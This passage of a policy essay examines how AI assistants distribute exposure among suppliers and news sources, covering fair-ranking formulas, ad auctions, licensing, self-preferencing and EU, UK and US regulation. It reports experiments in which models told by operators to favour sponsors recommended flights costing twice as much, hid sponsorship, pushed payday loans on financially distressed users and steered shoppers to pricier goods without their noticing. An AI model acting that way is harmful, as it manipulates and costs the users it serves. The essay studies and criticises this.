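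In tests, relevance scores inferred from simulated clicks could fail in two ways. Users click only on what they see, so clicks provide little evidence about the quality of items that never appear near the top. The scores may also be good enough to sort items without showing how much better one is than another, which proportional exposure requires. Using human judges instead is expensive, and judges struggle to say what another person would find relevant.

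Supporters of proportional exposure can reply that it at least doesn't make bias in the scores worse. In an example from Patro and colleagues, four workers are equally good, but biased training data gives two of them scores of 0.92 and 0.91 and the other two 0.90 and 0.89. If attention halves at each position, ranking by score gives the first pair four times as much exposure as the second. Proportional exposure would give the first pair only about 2% more. This reply is much weaker when the bias is large. If the second pair's scores were half what they should be, those workers would get about a third of the total exposure when they deserved half, and that split would be fair under the formula.

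### Exposure and income

Suppliers care about exposure mainly because it leads to sales, readers or work, but equal exposure can lead to very unequal results. Saito and Joachims note that a job site could show men mostly for high-paying jobs and women mostly for low-paying ones while giving each group the exposure it was due.

In another example from Patro and colleagues, the first three positions get attention of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Across two employers' searches, a red group and a blue group of workers each get a total exposure of 1.0. But the second employer discriminates against the blue group, skipping the blue worker at the top of the list and treating the two red workers below as first and second. The red group therefore gets 1.5 in actual attention, and the blue group gets 0.4.

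Equal exposure can also bring unequal audiences if it comes at different times. Suppose two news agencies publish equally good articles about the same event. The top position gets 60% of the attention and the second gets 40%. Agency A is on top at first, and agency B is on top later, when interest has fallen by half. Their total exposure is equal, but A's audience is 80% of the size of the initial total audience and B's is only 70%. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) proposes replacing exposure with estimates of income that change over time. The gap between exposure and income may be especially wide for publishers cited by AI assistants, since a reader who has the answer often has no reason to click.

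One response is to share out clicks instead of exposure. Singh and Joachims consider a rule that makes each group's clicks proportional to its relevance. The rule doesn't work for individual items, because in their model an item's clicks equal its exposure times its relevance. Making clicks proportional to relevance therefore gives every item the same exposure, however relevant it is.

Saito and Joachims borrow an alternative from the theory of fair division, which studies how to split goods among people who value them differently. They define an item's impact as the number of interested users who see it, and they propose two tests. No item should have more impact if given another item's set of positions, and no item should have less impact than it would if the order were completely random.

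Proportional exposure can fail both tests. In one example, two users each see one of two items. Item 1 has relevance 0.8 to the first user and 0.5 to the second, while item 2 has relevance 0.3 to the first and 0.4 to the second.

| Policy | Impact on item 1 | Impact on item 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show each user the more relevant item | 1.30 | 0 |
| Make exposure proportional to merit | 0.95 | 0.28 |
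| Choose at random | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Maximise the product of the two impacts | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Under proportional exposure, item 2 gets 0.28, less than the 0.35 it would get at random and the 0.42 it would get in item 1's positions. The last policy, which Saito and Joachims favour, shows item 1 to the first user and item 2 to the second. Maximising the product ensures that every item gets something, because a single zero would make the product zero.

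Whether the 0.28 is unfair depends on whether random order is the right baseline. Saito and Joachims argue that suppliers could get the exposure of a random order without any optimisation, so giving them less actively harms them. But a supplier of mediocre products benefits greatly from random order, and it isn't obvious that a good assistant owes it as much exposure. The comparison is more persuasive for a marketplace that suppliers pay to join than for an assistant's answer, where they may have contributed nothing.

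An assistant also has far more control over exposure than over income. For example, it can't make a biased employer interview someone. This is a practical reason to keep exposure as the measure, as long as nobody assumes that equal exposure will produce equal incomes.

### Suppliers with many items

A rule that gives every item equal exposure will favour providers with more items. Patro and colleagues describe two providers with two equally relevant items each. If the system recommends one item at a time and gives all four equal exposure, each provider gets 50% of the total. If the first provider adds a copy of one of its items and the system doesn't notice, each of the five items gets 20%, so the first provider gets 60%.

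Di Nunzio, Fabris and colleagues (2021) argue in *Incentives for Item Duplication under Fair Ranking Policies* that the reasoning behind fair ranking overlooks the incentive to duplicate items. They simulated queries with five competing items and duplicated one item at a time, making the copy either as relevant as the original or half as relevant. Copies can gain exposure under ordinary sorting too, but they found that common fair-ranking policies could reward copies more.

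In short answers, the effect of listing a duplicate depends on its quality. Suppose the maker of shoe A lists a duplicate, and the assistant names two shoes. If the duplicate scores 0.40, sorting by score never shows it, while proportional exposure raises the company's share from 21% to 28%. If it scores 0.80, like the original, sorting gives the company both places and so all the exposure, while proportional exposure gives it 34%. Proportional exposure therefore encourages companies to produce many poor copies, and sorting encourages them to produce one or two excellent ones.

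The obvious solution is to count suppliers instead of items. Singh and Joachims (2019) suggest treating everything from one seller or publisher as a group. But their formula uses the average exposure of a group's items, so in the example with the copied item, the first provider would still get 60%. Diaz and colleagues add up the exposure of a group's items instead, and a target of equal totals would give each provider 50%. But a company could then get more exposure by registering several brands and presenting itself as several suppliers. Equal totals would also disadvantage a publisher that really had written ten good articles when a rival had written one.

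Suppliers can also manipulate their scores, for example with fake reviews or clicks. Patro and colleagues warn that some will copy whatever is already popular, which narrows users' choices, but add that others will respond by improving what they sell. Fair-ranking rules change the incentives both to manipulate scores and to improve products. With sorting, raising shoe C's score from 0.78 to 0.80 would take it from none of the two-shoe answers to all of them. With proportional exposure, it would go from 40% of answers to 41%, so the seller would gain equally little from making a better shoe or buying fake reviews.

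## The view that the company running the assistant may sell or favour exposure

A supplier that an assistant leaves out may be willing to pay for a place beside the answer. Some people think the operator is entitled to sell that place, because it built the assistant and pays to run it. On this view, it is also entitled to promote its own products, as a supermarket does when it puts its own brands at eye level. Most defenders say users must be able to tell which placements are paid for.

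### The case for selling

The main argument is that advertising gives people an assistant they couldn't or wouldn't pay for. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the company's ad-supported free tier helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. Consumer research cited by the marketing firm WARC suggests that roughly four in five users would accept ads in return for free access, the trade publication Communicate reports.

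ChatGPT earns little from ads per user. Its ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by December 7, according to Search Engine Land. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put weekly users at more than 1.2 billion. That is about $2.50 per user a year, so one subscriber paying $20 a month brings in as much as 96 average users. Revenue per person who sees ads must be higher, since the 1.2 billion includes subscribers on ad-free plans and people in countries without ads.

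Advertising may also give the company a reason to offer a better assistant on its free plan. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of a single company choosing its plans and prices, points out that a more capable assistant can better identify what a shopper wants and match ads to it. But the paper warns that a sponsored comparison may favour a product that suits the user less well, and that people may trust the answer less if they suspect commercial influence.

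Paid placement can also help suppliers that the answer omits, but whether it spreads exposure depends on who buys the ad. In the earlier example, an answer naming shoes A and B had an HHI of about 5,260. If shoe C buys an ad that gets as much attention as third place on a results page, the HHI falls to about 3,630. If A buys the ad instead, the HHI rises to about 5,830.

### What an auction reveals

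Operators usually sell ads by auction. In a common design, each advertiser bids an amount per click, and the system multiplies the bid by the estimated chance of a click. If advertiser C bids $2 with a 3% chance, each showing is worth 6 cents to the operator. If advertiser D bids $4 with a 1% chance, each is worth 4 cents. C wins and pays just enough to match D, which is $1.33 per click.

With one place for sale, neither company gains by bidding less than a click is worth to it, because its own bid affects whether it wins, while the rival's bid sets the price it pays. Supporters can therefore argue that an auction gives the place to the company that values it most, using information about costs and profits that the operator couldn't get by asking.

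Bids in the auction reflect what a click is worth to the seller, though. Suppose C makes $20 on each sale and one click in 10 leads to a sale, while E makes $60 and one click in 15 leads to a sale. A click is then worth $2 to C and $4 to E. If their click rates are equal, E wins even though fewer of the people who click want its shoe. An operator can reduce this problem by giving more weight to relevance, but it would give up some revenue.

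### Who sells advertisements

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, for logged-in adults on its Free and Go plans. By October it offered them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages. OpenAI said at the launch that it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, or near sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics.

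At first, OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. In May, it introduced bidding by the click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By October the system was running auctions, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). According to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, advertisers now also use software from two outside firms, Magnite and PubMatic, to set budgets and place bids, but OpenAI's own system keeps control of the ads.

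Google sells ads in AI Mode. In late October it announced an expansion to 10 more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, and promised clear labels (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). In the United States it also began placing ads under follow-up questions. Advertisers there can't opt out of these placements, and Google doesn't tell them at which point in a conversation their ads appeared (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*). *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) described one shopping answer with four sponsored placements. If such an answer recommends two or three products, it contains more paid suggestions than unpaid ones. Adegbola reported that Google also plans ads for its Gemini app, where it would use conversations to identify people who may want to buy something.

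Anthropic refuses to sell ads and earns its revenue from subscriptions and business contracts. *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, and advertisers' influence on its answers. Anthropic concedes that advertising allows services such as email to be free, and that other AI companies might reasonably choose differently. It promises to be open about its reasons if it changes its mind.

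### Checkout fees

An operator can charge the seller when a user buys something through the assistant. When OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee on completed purchases and that the fee would not influence product results.

One advantage of a sales fee over an ad is that the seller pays nothing unless the user buys. But a percentage fee gives the operator a reason to favour expensive products, a flat fee gives it a reason to close as many sales as possible, and both give it a reason to favour merchants who pay over those who don't. Fees could also bring in much more than ads. On a $200 purchase, roughly the average that Meta reports for its Muse agent, a hypothetical 2% fee would bring in $4, more than ChatGPT's ads earn per weekly user in a year.

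Anthropic is interested in having Claude handle purchases from start to finish, provided the user initiates them. In its post, the company rejects advertising but doesn't mention commissions. Even without an advertiser, a commission would be hard to reconcile with its statement that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer".

### Content licences

Under a licence, the operator pays the publisher. OpenAI, for example, has signed deals with the Associated Press and Axel Springer. A licence may cover training, the display of articles in answers, or both. Supporters see this as fair payment for work the assistant uses, and it can offset some of the loss when people no longer click through to the publisher's site.

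A licence can affect exposure even if the contract doesn't promise any. An operator that pays a flat annual fee can use another licensed article at no extra cost, which gives it a reason to use that publisher often. If it pays for each use, it saves money by citing someone else. Publishers without a licence may also block the assistant from their pages. The British think tank IPPR has looked at how such deals might affect which news sources appear in answers. Small publishers are at a disadvantage because negotiating with thousands of them costs an operator far more than negotiating with a few large groups.

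### The company's own products

An operator that also runs a shop, a map service or a booking site can have its assistant favour them without being paid to. Competition lawyers call this self-preferencing. It can be innocent, because a company's own services may work better together and save the user time. But Zac and Gal warn that if a dominant platform controls the assistant, its design choices can shut out rivals even without an explicit rule against them.

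*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that assistants disclose their company's ties to the subject of a question. For example, Grok could remind someone who asks about Elon Musk that his ownership makes a neutral answer unlikely. OpenAI's 2025 rules went further on one point by forbidding the model to pursue sales for OpenAI as a goal.

The evidence on whether assistants favour their developers is weak. Everything-PR's *Every Major AI Assistant Favors Its Parent Company* (2026) reports a benchmark by the public-relations firm 5W, which compared how often each assistant recommended its own developer with how often rival assistants recommended that developer. This comparison can't separate favouritism from differences in training data or in the pages each system retrieves. A better test would show each assistant descriptions of similar products, with the developers' names swapped at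 random. If a developer's name made only its own assistant more likely to choose a product, that would be good evidence of favouritism.

### When a sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's

Researchers have tested what models do when an operator tells them to favour a sponsor. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues reported that most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) with two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and ten models whose weights anyone can download.

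The model plays a booking assistant for a travel site that has sponsorship deals with three airlines. A user wants to fly to Mumbai and can take either of two flights on comparable schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one for $500 to $700. The ten downloadable models chose the sponsored flight in 47% of trials overall, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%.

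These rates depend on how researchers classify the replies. When three different models judged the same replies, the average rates were 47%, 65% and 71%. An early version of the test gave a rate below 5% because the judging model ran out of its text allowance before reaching a verdict. The finding that models often favour the sponsor is more reliable than any particular percentage.

The size of the site's commission made little difference. When Maier and colleagues raised it from 1% to 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate moved by at most 7 percentage points. When they raised the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000, the rate rose from 10–15% to around 90%. The model seems to have responded to whether the user could afford the more expensive flight. This takes some account of the user's interests, but even a rich traveller gains nothing from paying double for a similar flight.

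In another test, the user asked to book the cheaper airline, but GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored alternative in 79 of 100 trials, and in 71% of those cases it didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship. The worst results came when the user was in financial distress and the operator told the model to promote payday lenders. Both OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers got these counts from a keyword search, so a warning against payday loans would also count as promotion. They checked 30 replies and estimated the error rate at under 2%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be nearly 10%.

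Users could easily defend themselves in the flight test. Asking first for a neutral comparison table and then for the cheapest acceptable flight cut sponsored recommendations to 1% in the downloadable models and to zero in the OpenAI ones. The paper's title credits the table, but the request also told the model to choose on price, which is enough to determine the choice without a table. Asking the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors is a cleaner test, and it worked nearly as well, with rates of 3.7% and 1.5% respectively. Both defences require the user to suspect a problem. The operator could also tell the model to serve only the customer, but this only lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

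None of this shows that ChatGPT's or Google's answers favour advertisers. The researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, and OpenAI says it keeps ads out of its answers. The results are more relevant to other companies that build shopping or travel assistants on these models, and newer models may behave differently.

Zac and Gal tested the effect on people by giving 265 participants €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and letting them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. The last group spent over €1 more on average than those using search, on products with similar customer ratings. Participants didn't notice the steering. Ratings are a crude measure of quality, but the result fits a general worry that people can follow slanted advice and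 still find it helpful.

### Whether labels and separation are enough

Users who can't detect steering can't punish it by leaving. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that this limits the usefulness of ad labels. A label identifies the ad, but users can't check whether the operator has also adjusted the answer above it.

Ordinary quality tests might not detect an adjustment either, since a model can still solve problems and recall facts while favouring one brand over another. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting a model to work ads into its replies lowered its scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

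OpenAI's response is to keep the system that selects ads separate from the one that writes answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, looks for matching ads, and has a language model nominate candidates. If the ad system fails, the answer still arrives on time. This separation is a real safeguard because the model writing the answer needn't know who is advertising.

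Separating ads from answers doesn't prevent the company from changing the model that writes the answers. OpenAI could, for instance, train it to encourage the sort of shopping conversations that attract ads, without ever mentioning an advertiser. Anthropic similarly objects that separate ads still give a company a reason to maximise the time people spend with the assistant, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. In Anthropic's example, a user who can't sleep needs help finding the cause, but an ad-funded assistant also has a reason to look for something to sell.

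Another worry is that the separation won't last. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that commercial pressure could weaken early safeguards, as Communicate reported, and compared the situation to Facebook's history. In August, OpenAI said it would explore ways for businesses to interact with users "in more native ways". The Next Web (2026) had reported in April that the advertising firm Smartly was helping to build ads that hold a conversation with the user. A label on such an ad would show who paid, but people may find that harder to remember after several friendly replies.

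OpenAI points to its own measurements of users' trust, which showed no effect from ads early in the trial and remained strong as ads spread to more countries. This is weak evidence that the answers are neutral, because shoppers in Zac and Gal's experiment didn't blame the chatbot that steered them. Outsiders could test neutrality more directly by asking ChatGPT the same questions before and after companies start advertising, with the starting dates chosen at random, and counting how often the answers name each company. If ads have no influence, the counts shouldn't change.

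### Collusion without an agreement

When an agent does the choosing, a marketplace can sell the top places in the list that the agent reads, and the user may never see the list or any labels marking paid places. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, argues that this can harm buyers even if nobody plans it. The marketplace learns that selling top places is profitable, and sellers learn which descriptions increase sales. Both profit from the agent's biases without agreeing to anything. Laws against collusion may therefore not apply, because they usually require evidence of coordination.

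Affonso simulated a market with one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent. The agent scores each product as follows:

U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

The bias term adds 0.90 for a place in the top three, another 0.40 for first place, 1.20 for a badge such as "Top Pick", and up to 1.50 for a manipulative description, which has the most effect near the top of the ranking. It subtracts 0.35 for a "Sponsored" label. The agent then chooses a product at random, with higher-scoring products more likely to be chosen. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform learns how much weight to give sellers' bids when it ranks products, and sellers learn how much to bid and how aggressively to write. Consumer surplus is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

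| Who adapts | Average consumer surplus | Change from the fair market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (ranking by quality) | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The combined loss is 19.7 percentage points larger than the 17.4% obtained by adding the separate effects. Affonso attributes the extra loss to the platform deciding who gets the favoured places and manipulative descriptions turning those places into sales. When the platform ranks by quality, better sellers earn more per sale and can spend more on their descriptions, which helps buyers find them. When it ranks by bids, the worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

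All of these percentages depend on the numbers in the formula, and no language model made any of the choices. Affonso based the position bonuses on tests of real models, including one in which shopping agents chose from the top half of a list 77% of the time, but took the value of a badge from research on human shoppers. Setting the biases to zero reduces the extra harm of combining the two strategies from 19.7 points to 0.7.

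The assumption about quality matters just as much. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, while the worst has a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32. Before any bias, their scores differ by only 0.05, so the agent can barely tell them apart. If the worst product is listed first and the best fourth, the agent is about 3.5 times as likely to choose the worst. But by the same formula, an agent with no biases would choose almost at random and give buyers an average surplus of about 0.14, less than the 0.191 they get when platform and sellers both exploit the biased agent. In the fair market, the bias towards the top helps buyers because the best products are listed there. A real agent with better judgement would probably gain less from a good ranking and lose less from a bad one. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm fell to 10.6 points.

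Another problem with the platform-only result is that sellers bid nothing in that condition, and the platform's profit in the model is a share of the winning bid. The platform therefore earns zero whatever it does and, as the paper describes it, has nothing to learn from. This makes the 27% loss hard to interpret, along with the claim that the two strategies do more harm together than separately. The 37.1% loss doesn't depend on that comparison.

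In Affonso's simulation, with the platform's ranking rule fixed, sellers' tactics helped buyers even when bids had a weight of 0.67 and quality only 0.33. They did serious harm when bids alone decided the order. If this held in real markets, it would support the view that a marketplace can sell a good deal of influence over its rankings as long as quality still counts. But Affonso tested no bid weight between 0.67 and 1, so the simulation doesn't show how much quality has to count before buyers are safe.

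## The view that exposure must stay plural for markets and public debate

Even when each of an assistant's answers suits the person who asked, the answers together can harm people who took no part in the conversations. For example, a new company may never reach enough customers to survive, and voters may hear about politics from two newspapers instead of ten. People who worry about this want exposure to stay plural, meaning spread across enough independent firms and sources for markets and public debate to work well.

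### Harm outside the conversation

Shoe E in the earlier example got 13% of the exposure on a page of five and none in an answer naming two. Suppose 100,000 people a year buy shoes this way and sales follow exposure. E's maker earns $40 a pair after production costs and has fixed costs of $500,000 a year, so it needs to sell 12,500 pairs a year to break even. It would sell about 13,000 if buyers saw the page, but with the short answers it would sell none and close, as might the makers of C and D. No user got a noticeably worse answer, because the five shoes were almost equally good. But if A and B then face less competition and raise their prices by $5, buyers pay $500,000 more a year, most of it paid by people who ask after the other companies have closed.

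The example assumes that E can't reach buyers in any other way, so the harm depends on how many people rely on assistants. Zac and Gal expect barriers to entry to rise as more people rely on them. They warn that competition would depend more on access to recommender systems and less on price or quality.

The argument about news is similar. A newspaper that exposes a corrupt council benefits residents who never read it, and they lose too if it closes for lack of readers. Citizens who all rely on the same few outlets share those outlets' mistakes and blind spots. The think tank IPPR warns in *Revealed* (2026) that heavy use of some outlets could amplify particular viewpoints without users knowing. IPPR adds in *AI's got news for you* (2026) that an assistant's choice of sources can change overnight, so a publisher could lose much of its audience without doing anything differently.

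### Exposure diversity as an aim of media policy

Governments have long tried to keep news plural by acting on supply, for example by limiting how many newspapers one owner can hold or by funding public broadcasters. A varied supply does not guarantee exposure diversity, which is the variety of sources and viewpoints that people actually encounter. A country with 40 newspapers has little exposure diversity if everyone reads the same one. In media policy, "exposure" usually means what people read or watch, which is closer to attention than to a source's chance of being seen.

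Exposure can be diverse across a population without being diverse for any one person. Suppose there are five good news outlets, and an assistant cites the same two to everyone. If users give both equal attention, the HHI is 5,000. If the assistant instead shows each fifth of its users a different outlet, the HHI across all users falls to 2,000, the lowest possible with five outlets. All five have an audience, which may satisfy someone concerned about markets, but each citizen hears from only one. If the assistant rotated evenly through pairs of outlets, the HHI would also be 2,000, and regular users would eventually see all five.

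One objection to exposure diversity as a policy aim is that adults are entitled to read a single newspaper if they like. This objection is less persuasive when the assistant, rather than the reader, chose the newspaper.

### Foreclosure and gatekeepers

Competition law deals mainly with the market side. A central concern is foreclosure, in which a powerful firm's conduct cuts rivals off from customers or from something they need to compete. Self-preferencing, where a firm favors its own products, can have this effect if the firm controls the main route to customers. An assistant could foreclose a rival travel site by never naming it. Zac and Gal think this would be harder to detect and challenge than a skewed ranking, because it takes the form of advice.

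Under traditional antitrust law, an authority has to prove that a firm is dominant and has abused its position, which can take years. In 2018 the European Commission found that Google had abused its dominance, in particular through pre-installation agreements and licensing conditions for apps on Android phones. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of around €4.1 billion on July 2, 2026, ending Google's appeals (*Google Android*, 2026). The case concerned how Google Search reached users, not the content of answers. The same question about access to users now arises for assistants, since many people will use whichever one comes with the phone.

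The EU and the UK have since passed laws that let regulators designate a few very large firms in advance and give them standing duties. In the EU's Digital Markets Act these firms are "gatekeepers", and in UK law they have "strategic market status".

### What EU law covers

The Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from others. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search had broken this rule by favouring Google's own shopping, flight, train, hotel, local, translation, sports and games services. The fine was €460 million, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), which also covers a separate fine over Google's app store.

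Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, explains the test the Commission applied:

1. Google offers a service that is distinct from search and appears on, in or beside the search results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that Google also ranks there.
3. Google treats its own service more favourably.

The first step, deciding whether a box on the results page is a distinct service, will probably matter most for AI answers. A box counts as one if users can compare offers in it and begin a purchase, or do something unrelated to searching, such as play solitaire. It also counts if Google fills it from a pre-selected pool of sources instead of the whole web. The sports results counted as a distinct service because Google relied mostly on licensed data.

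Rijo notes that the finding doesn't include AI Overviews. The same reasoning could still apply to some AI answers. An overview that summarises pages from across the web looks much like search, but a shopping answer that lets the user compare prices and buy might be a distinct service, as might an answer written mostly from licensed articles. Even then, the ban would help only companies that compete with Google's own services. Gatekeepers must also rank on fair and non-discriminatory terms, but an overview that always named the same two independent shoe brands because they scored highest would probably comply.

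The European Commission has also tried to help rival assistants compete. Its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced binding measures on July 16 that give competing AI services equal access to features of Android devices. A second set of measures gives rival search engines access to data that only Google can collect at scale. Both sets may increase the number of good assistants, but they don't regulate what any assistant includes in an answer.

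The Digital Services Act comes closer to the concern about public debate. On August 31 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first chatbot to come under the act (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). It had been unclear whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links counted as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued that it did, because classification should depend on the function a service performs.

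The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet additional duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks from ChatGPT and its algorithms. Under the Act, these risks include harm to the freedom and pluralism of the media, so the Commission could ask OpenAI whether ChatGPT's choice of news sources is too narrow. But the Act sets no minimum number of sources, and OpenAI makes the first assessment itself. The Act probably does little for a shoe company, because its absence from an answer is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many open questions to remain until the Commission begins supervising in practice.

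### The US remedies and "assistant neutrality"

In 2025, a US federal court imposed remedies for Google's abuse of its monopoly in general search. Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, explains that the court restricted exclusive default contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google must also share certain data and supply search results to rivals. The court did not address how assistants present information, what they base answers on or how visible they make other people's content.

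Srinivasan proposes to fill this gap with "assistant neutrality". The idea starts from two points of control. A company can influence which assistant responds when someone presses a button or speaks a wake word, and it can influence how the assistant builds and credits the answer. Srinivasan would impose four duties:

1. Contracts could not tie a device's button or wake word to one assistant, and users could switch easily.
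2. Assistants would disclose what an answer relied on, with links to specific sources where feasible.
3. Competing assistants could buy access to web indexes and important datasets on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
4. An independent overseer would publish figures on device contracts, grants of data access and the share of answers that credit their sources.

The legal basis would be Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. In 2013 the Commission closed an investigation into Google's alleged search bias without finding a violation in how Google ranked or presented results. Srinivasan thinks the position has changed because in 2022 the Commission adopted a broader reading of Section 5 that covers opaque or coercive conduct at an early stage.

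The proposal would make it easier to see which sources an assistant used, but not which ones the assistant passed over. The published figures have the same weakness, since an assistant that cited the same newspaper in every answer would score 100% for attribution. The duties on devices and data could indirectly increase variety if new assistants chose different sources.

### What the UK requires of Google's answers

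Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further in regulating the contents of AI answers. It designated Google's general search service in October 2025 and imposed two relevant sets of duties in June 2026. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of June 3 concerns publishers, which here means anyone who puts content on the web. Google must let them withhold their content from AI training and from grounding, in which a system bases an answer on pages it has fetched. Google may not rank them lower in ordinary search results for doing so. Most of these duties took effect on December 3, and controls for individual pages follow in March 2027.

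The CMA's fair ranking notice, dated June 17 and also titled *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, takes effect on December 17. Google must rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and apply the same criteria to its own products as to equivalent ones from others. Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises on Google or has a contract with it, so a licensing deal can't raise a publisher's ranking.

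| Google's duty in the UK | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Gemini assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let publishers withhold their content | Yes | Yes |
| Explain how it uses their content | Yes | Yes |
| Give publishers figures on how users engage with it | Yes | No |
| Credit sources clearly and let users reach them | Yes | No |
| Rank unpaid results by objective criteria | Yes | No |

These duties apply only to Google, not to ChatGPT or Perplexity, and they exclude advertisements. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, Google can still decide how much of the page to give to paid content. It may also fill its flights box with only its own data, though it must use the same criteria to decide where the box goes. When Google launches a new feature, it can be exempt for up to six months from treating its own products equally if it needs the time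 for testing.

Neither notice requires a range of sources. An AI Overview that always cited the two highest-scoring pages would satisfy the ranking rule, provided Google scored everyone the same way. The publisher notice mentions "source diversity" only as a factor that Google's approach to crediting sources should reflect, along with design and the user's experience.

Publishers can complain to Google that a significant ranking change is distorting a market in which they are active. If at least 50 of them do so within 30 business days, Google must inform the CMA. A complaint that one publisher has merely fallen behind another doesn't qualify. The threshold of 50 would be hard to reach in a market with only 20 sellers, although the CMA can take up a change on its own initiative. The process also leaves out companies that never managed to enter the market, because they aren't active in it.

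The right to withhold content could make answers less plural at first. IPPR found the BBC missing from ChatGPT's news answers, and the BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its work. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) argues that publishers will gain in the longer run, because control over their content will strengthen their position in negotiations with Google and help them keep the web traffic they depend on. That is plausible for a large newspaper, whose absence Google would notice, but a small site that opts out may lose its place to a similar one that hasn't.

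The CMA may soon extend the crediting duty beyond Google. In September the CMA (2026) proposed that people choose their search service when they first use an Android phone or Chrome, with a reminder every year. The options could include AI assistants, and every service on the list would have to credit publishers fairly. The CMA expects to decide by the end of the year. Google opposes including assistants, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026), and the search company DuckDuckGo says the method for allocating places could favour large AI apps. A choice screen is also a short list, so it raises the same problem of who gets included.

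KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, criticised the CMA's earlier proposals for doing little to open distribution channels or give rival search services the data they need (KGI, 2026). The September plan partly addresses distribution but not data.

### Labels, collective licences and public money

The CMA has left the question of paying publishers for later. It says it will develop extra rules if publishers need them to get "a fair exchange of value" from Google. IPPR wants the British government to act now. It proposes collective licensing, in which many publishers negotiate with AI companies together, so that small publishers as well as large ones get paid.

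A collective licence could also remove one reason to favour particular outlets. If an AI company pays a single flat fee for all members' articles, no member is cheaper to use than another. But if 100 publishers divided a £10 million fee according to how often assistants cited them, one with 30% of the citations would receive £3 million, while the other 99 would average about £71,000. An equal split would support more newsrooms, but it would also pay publishers whose work nobody uses.

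IPPR's second proposal is a standard "nutrition label" that shows users where an AI news answer comes from and what shaped it. A label might show that the AI company has a licence with the newspaper it cites, or that a major broadcaster has blocked access. Users could then look elsewhere if the selection was narrow. Most users probably won't, judging by how rarely people clicked on links in Google's overviews, so labels may be more useful to journalists and regulators than to ordinary users.

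IPPR also recommends public funding for independent news, including an AI news service led by the BBC. This would add an option without restricting any company's answers, though it would increase exposure diversity only if people used it.

### Objections and replies

Critics of these policies argue that no neutral baseline exists. Any answer that cites two outlets out of fifty favours those two, and nobody agrees on what share each outlet should get. Allocating shares by audience size would preserve established newspapers' lead, while equal shares would give a careless blog as much exposure as the BBC. The CMA has largely avoided the issue. During its consultation, a few companies asked it to define "objective" criteria more clearly and tie them to standards that outsiders could verify. The CMA replied in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that the plain meaning of the word was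 clear enough. That seems optimistic, since two competent engineers could score the same pages differently and both be objective in the ordinary sense.

Srinivasan replies that assistant neutrality doesn't require anyone to re-rank results or prescribe a layout. Regulators can also identify favouritism without knowing the ideal order. They could ask, for example, whether Google's flights box would keep its place if another company owned it. But this defends only rules against favouritism, and an assistant that follows them may still cite the same two outlets every time.

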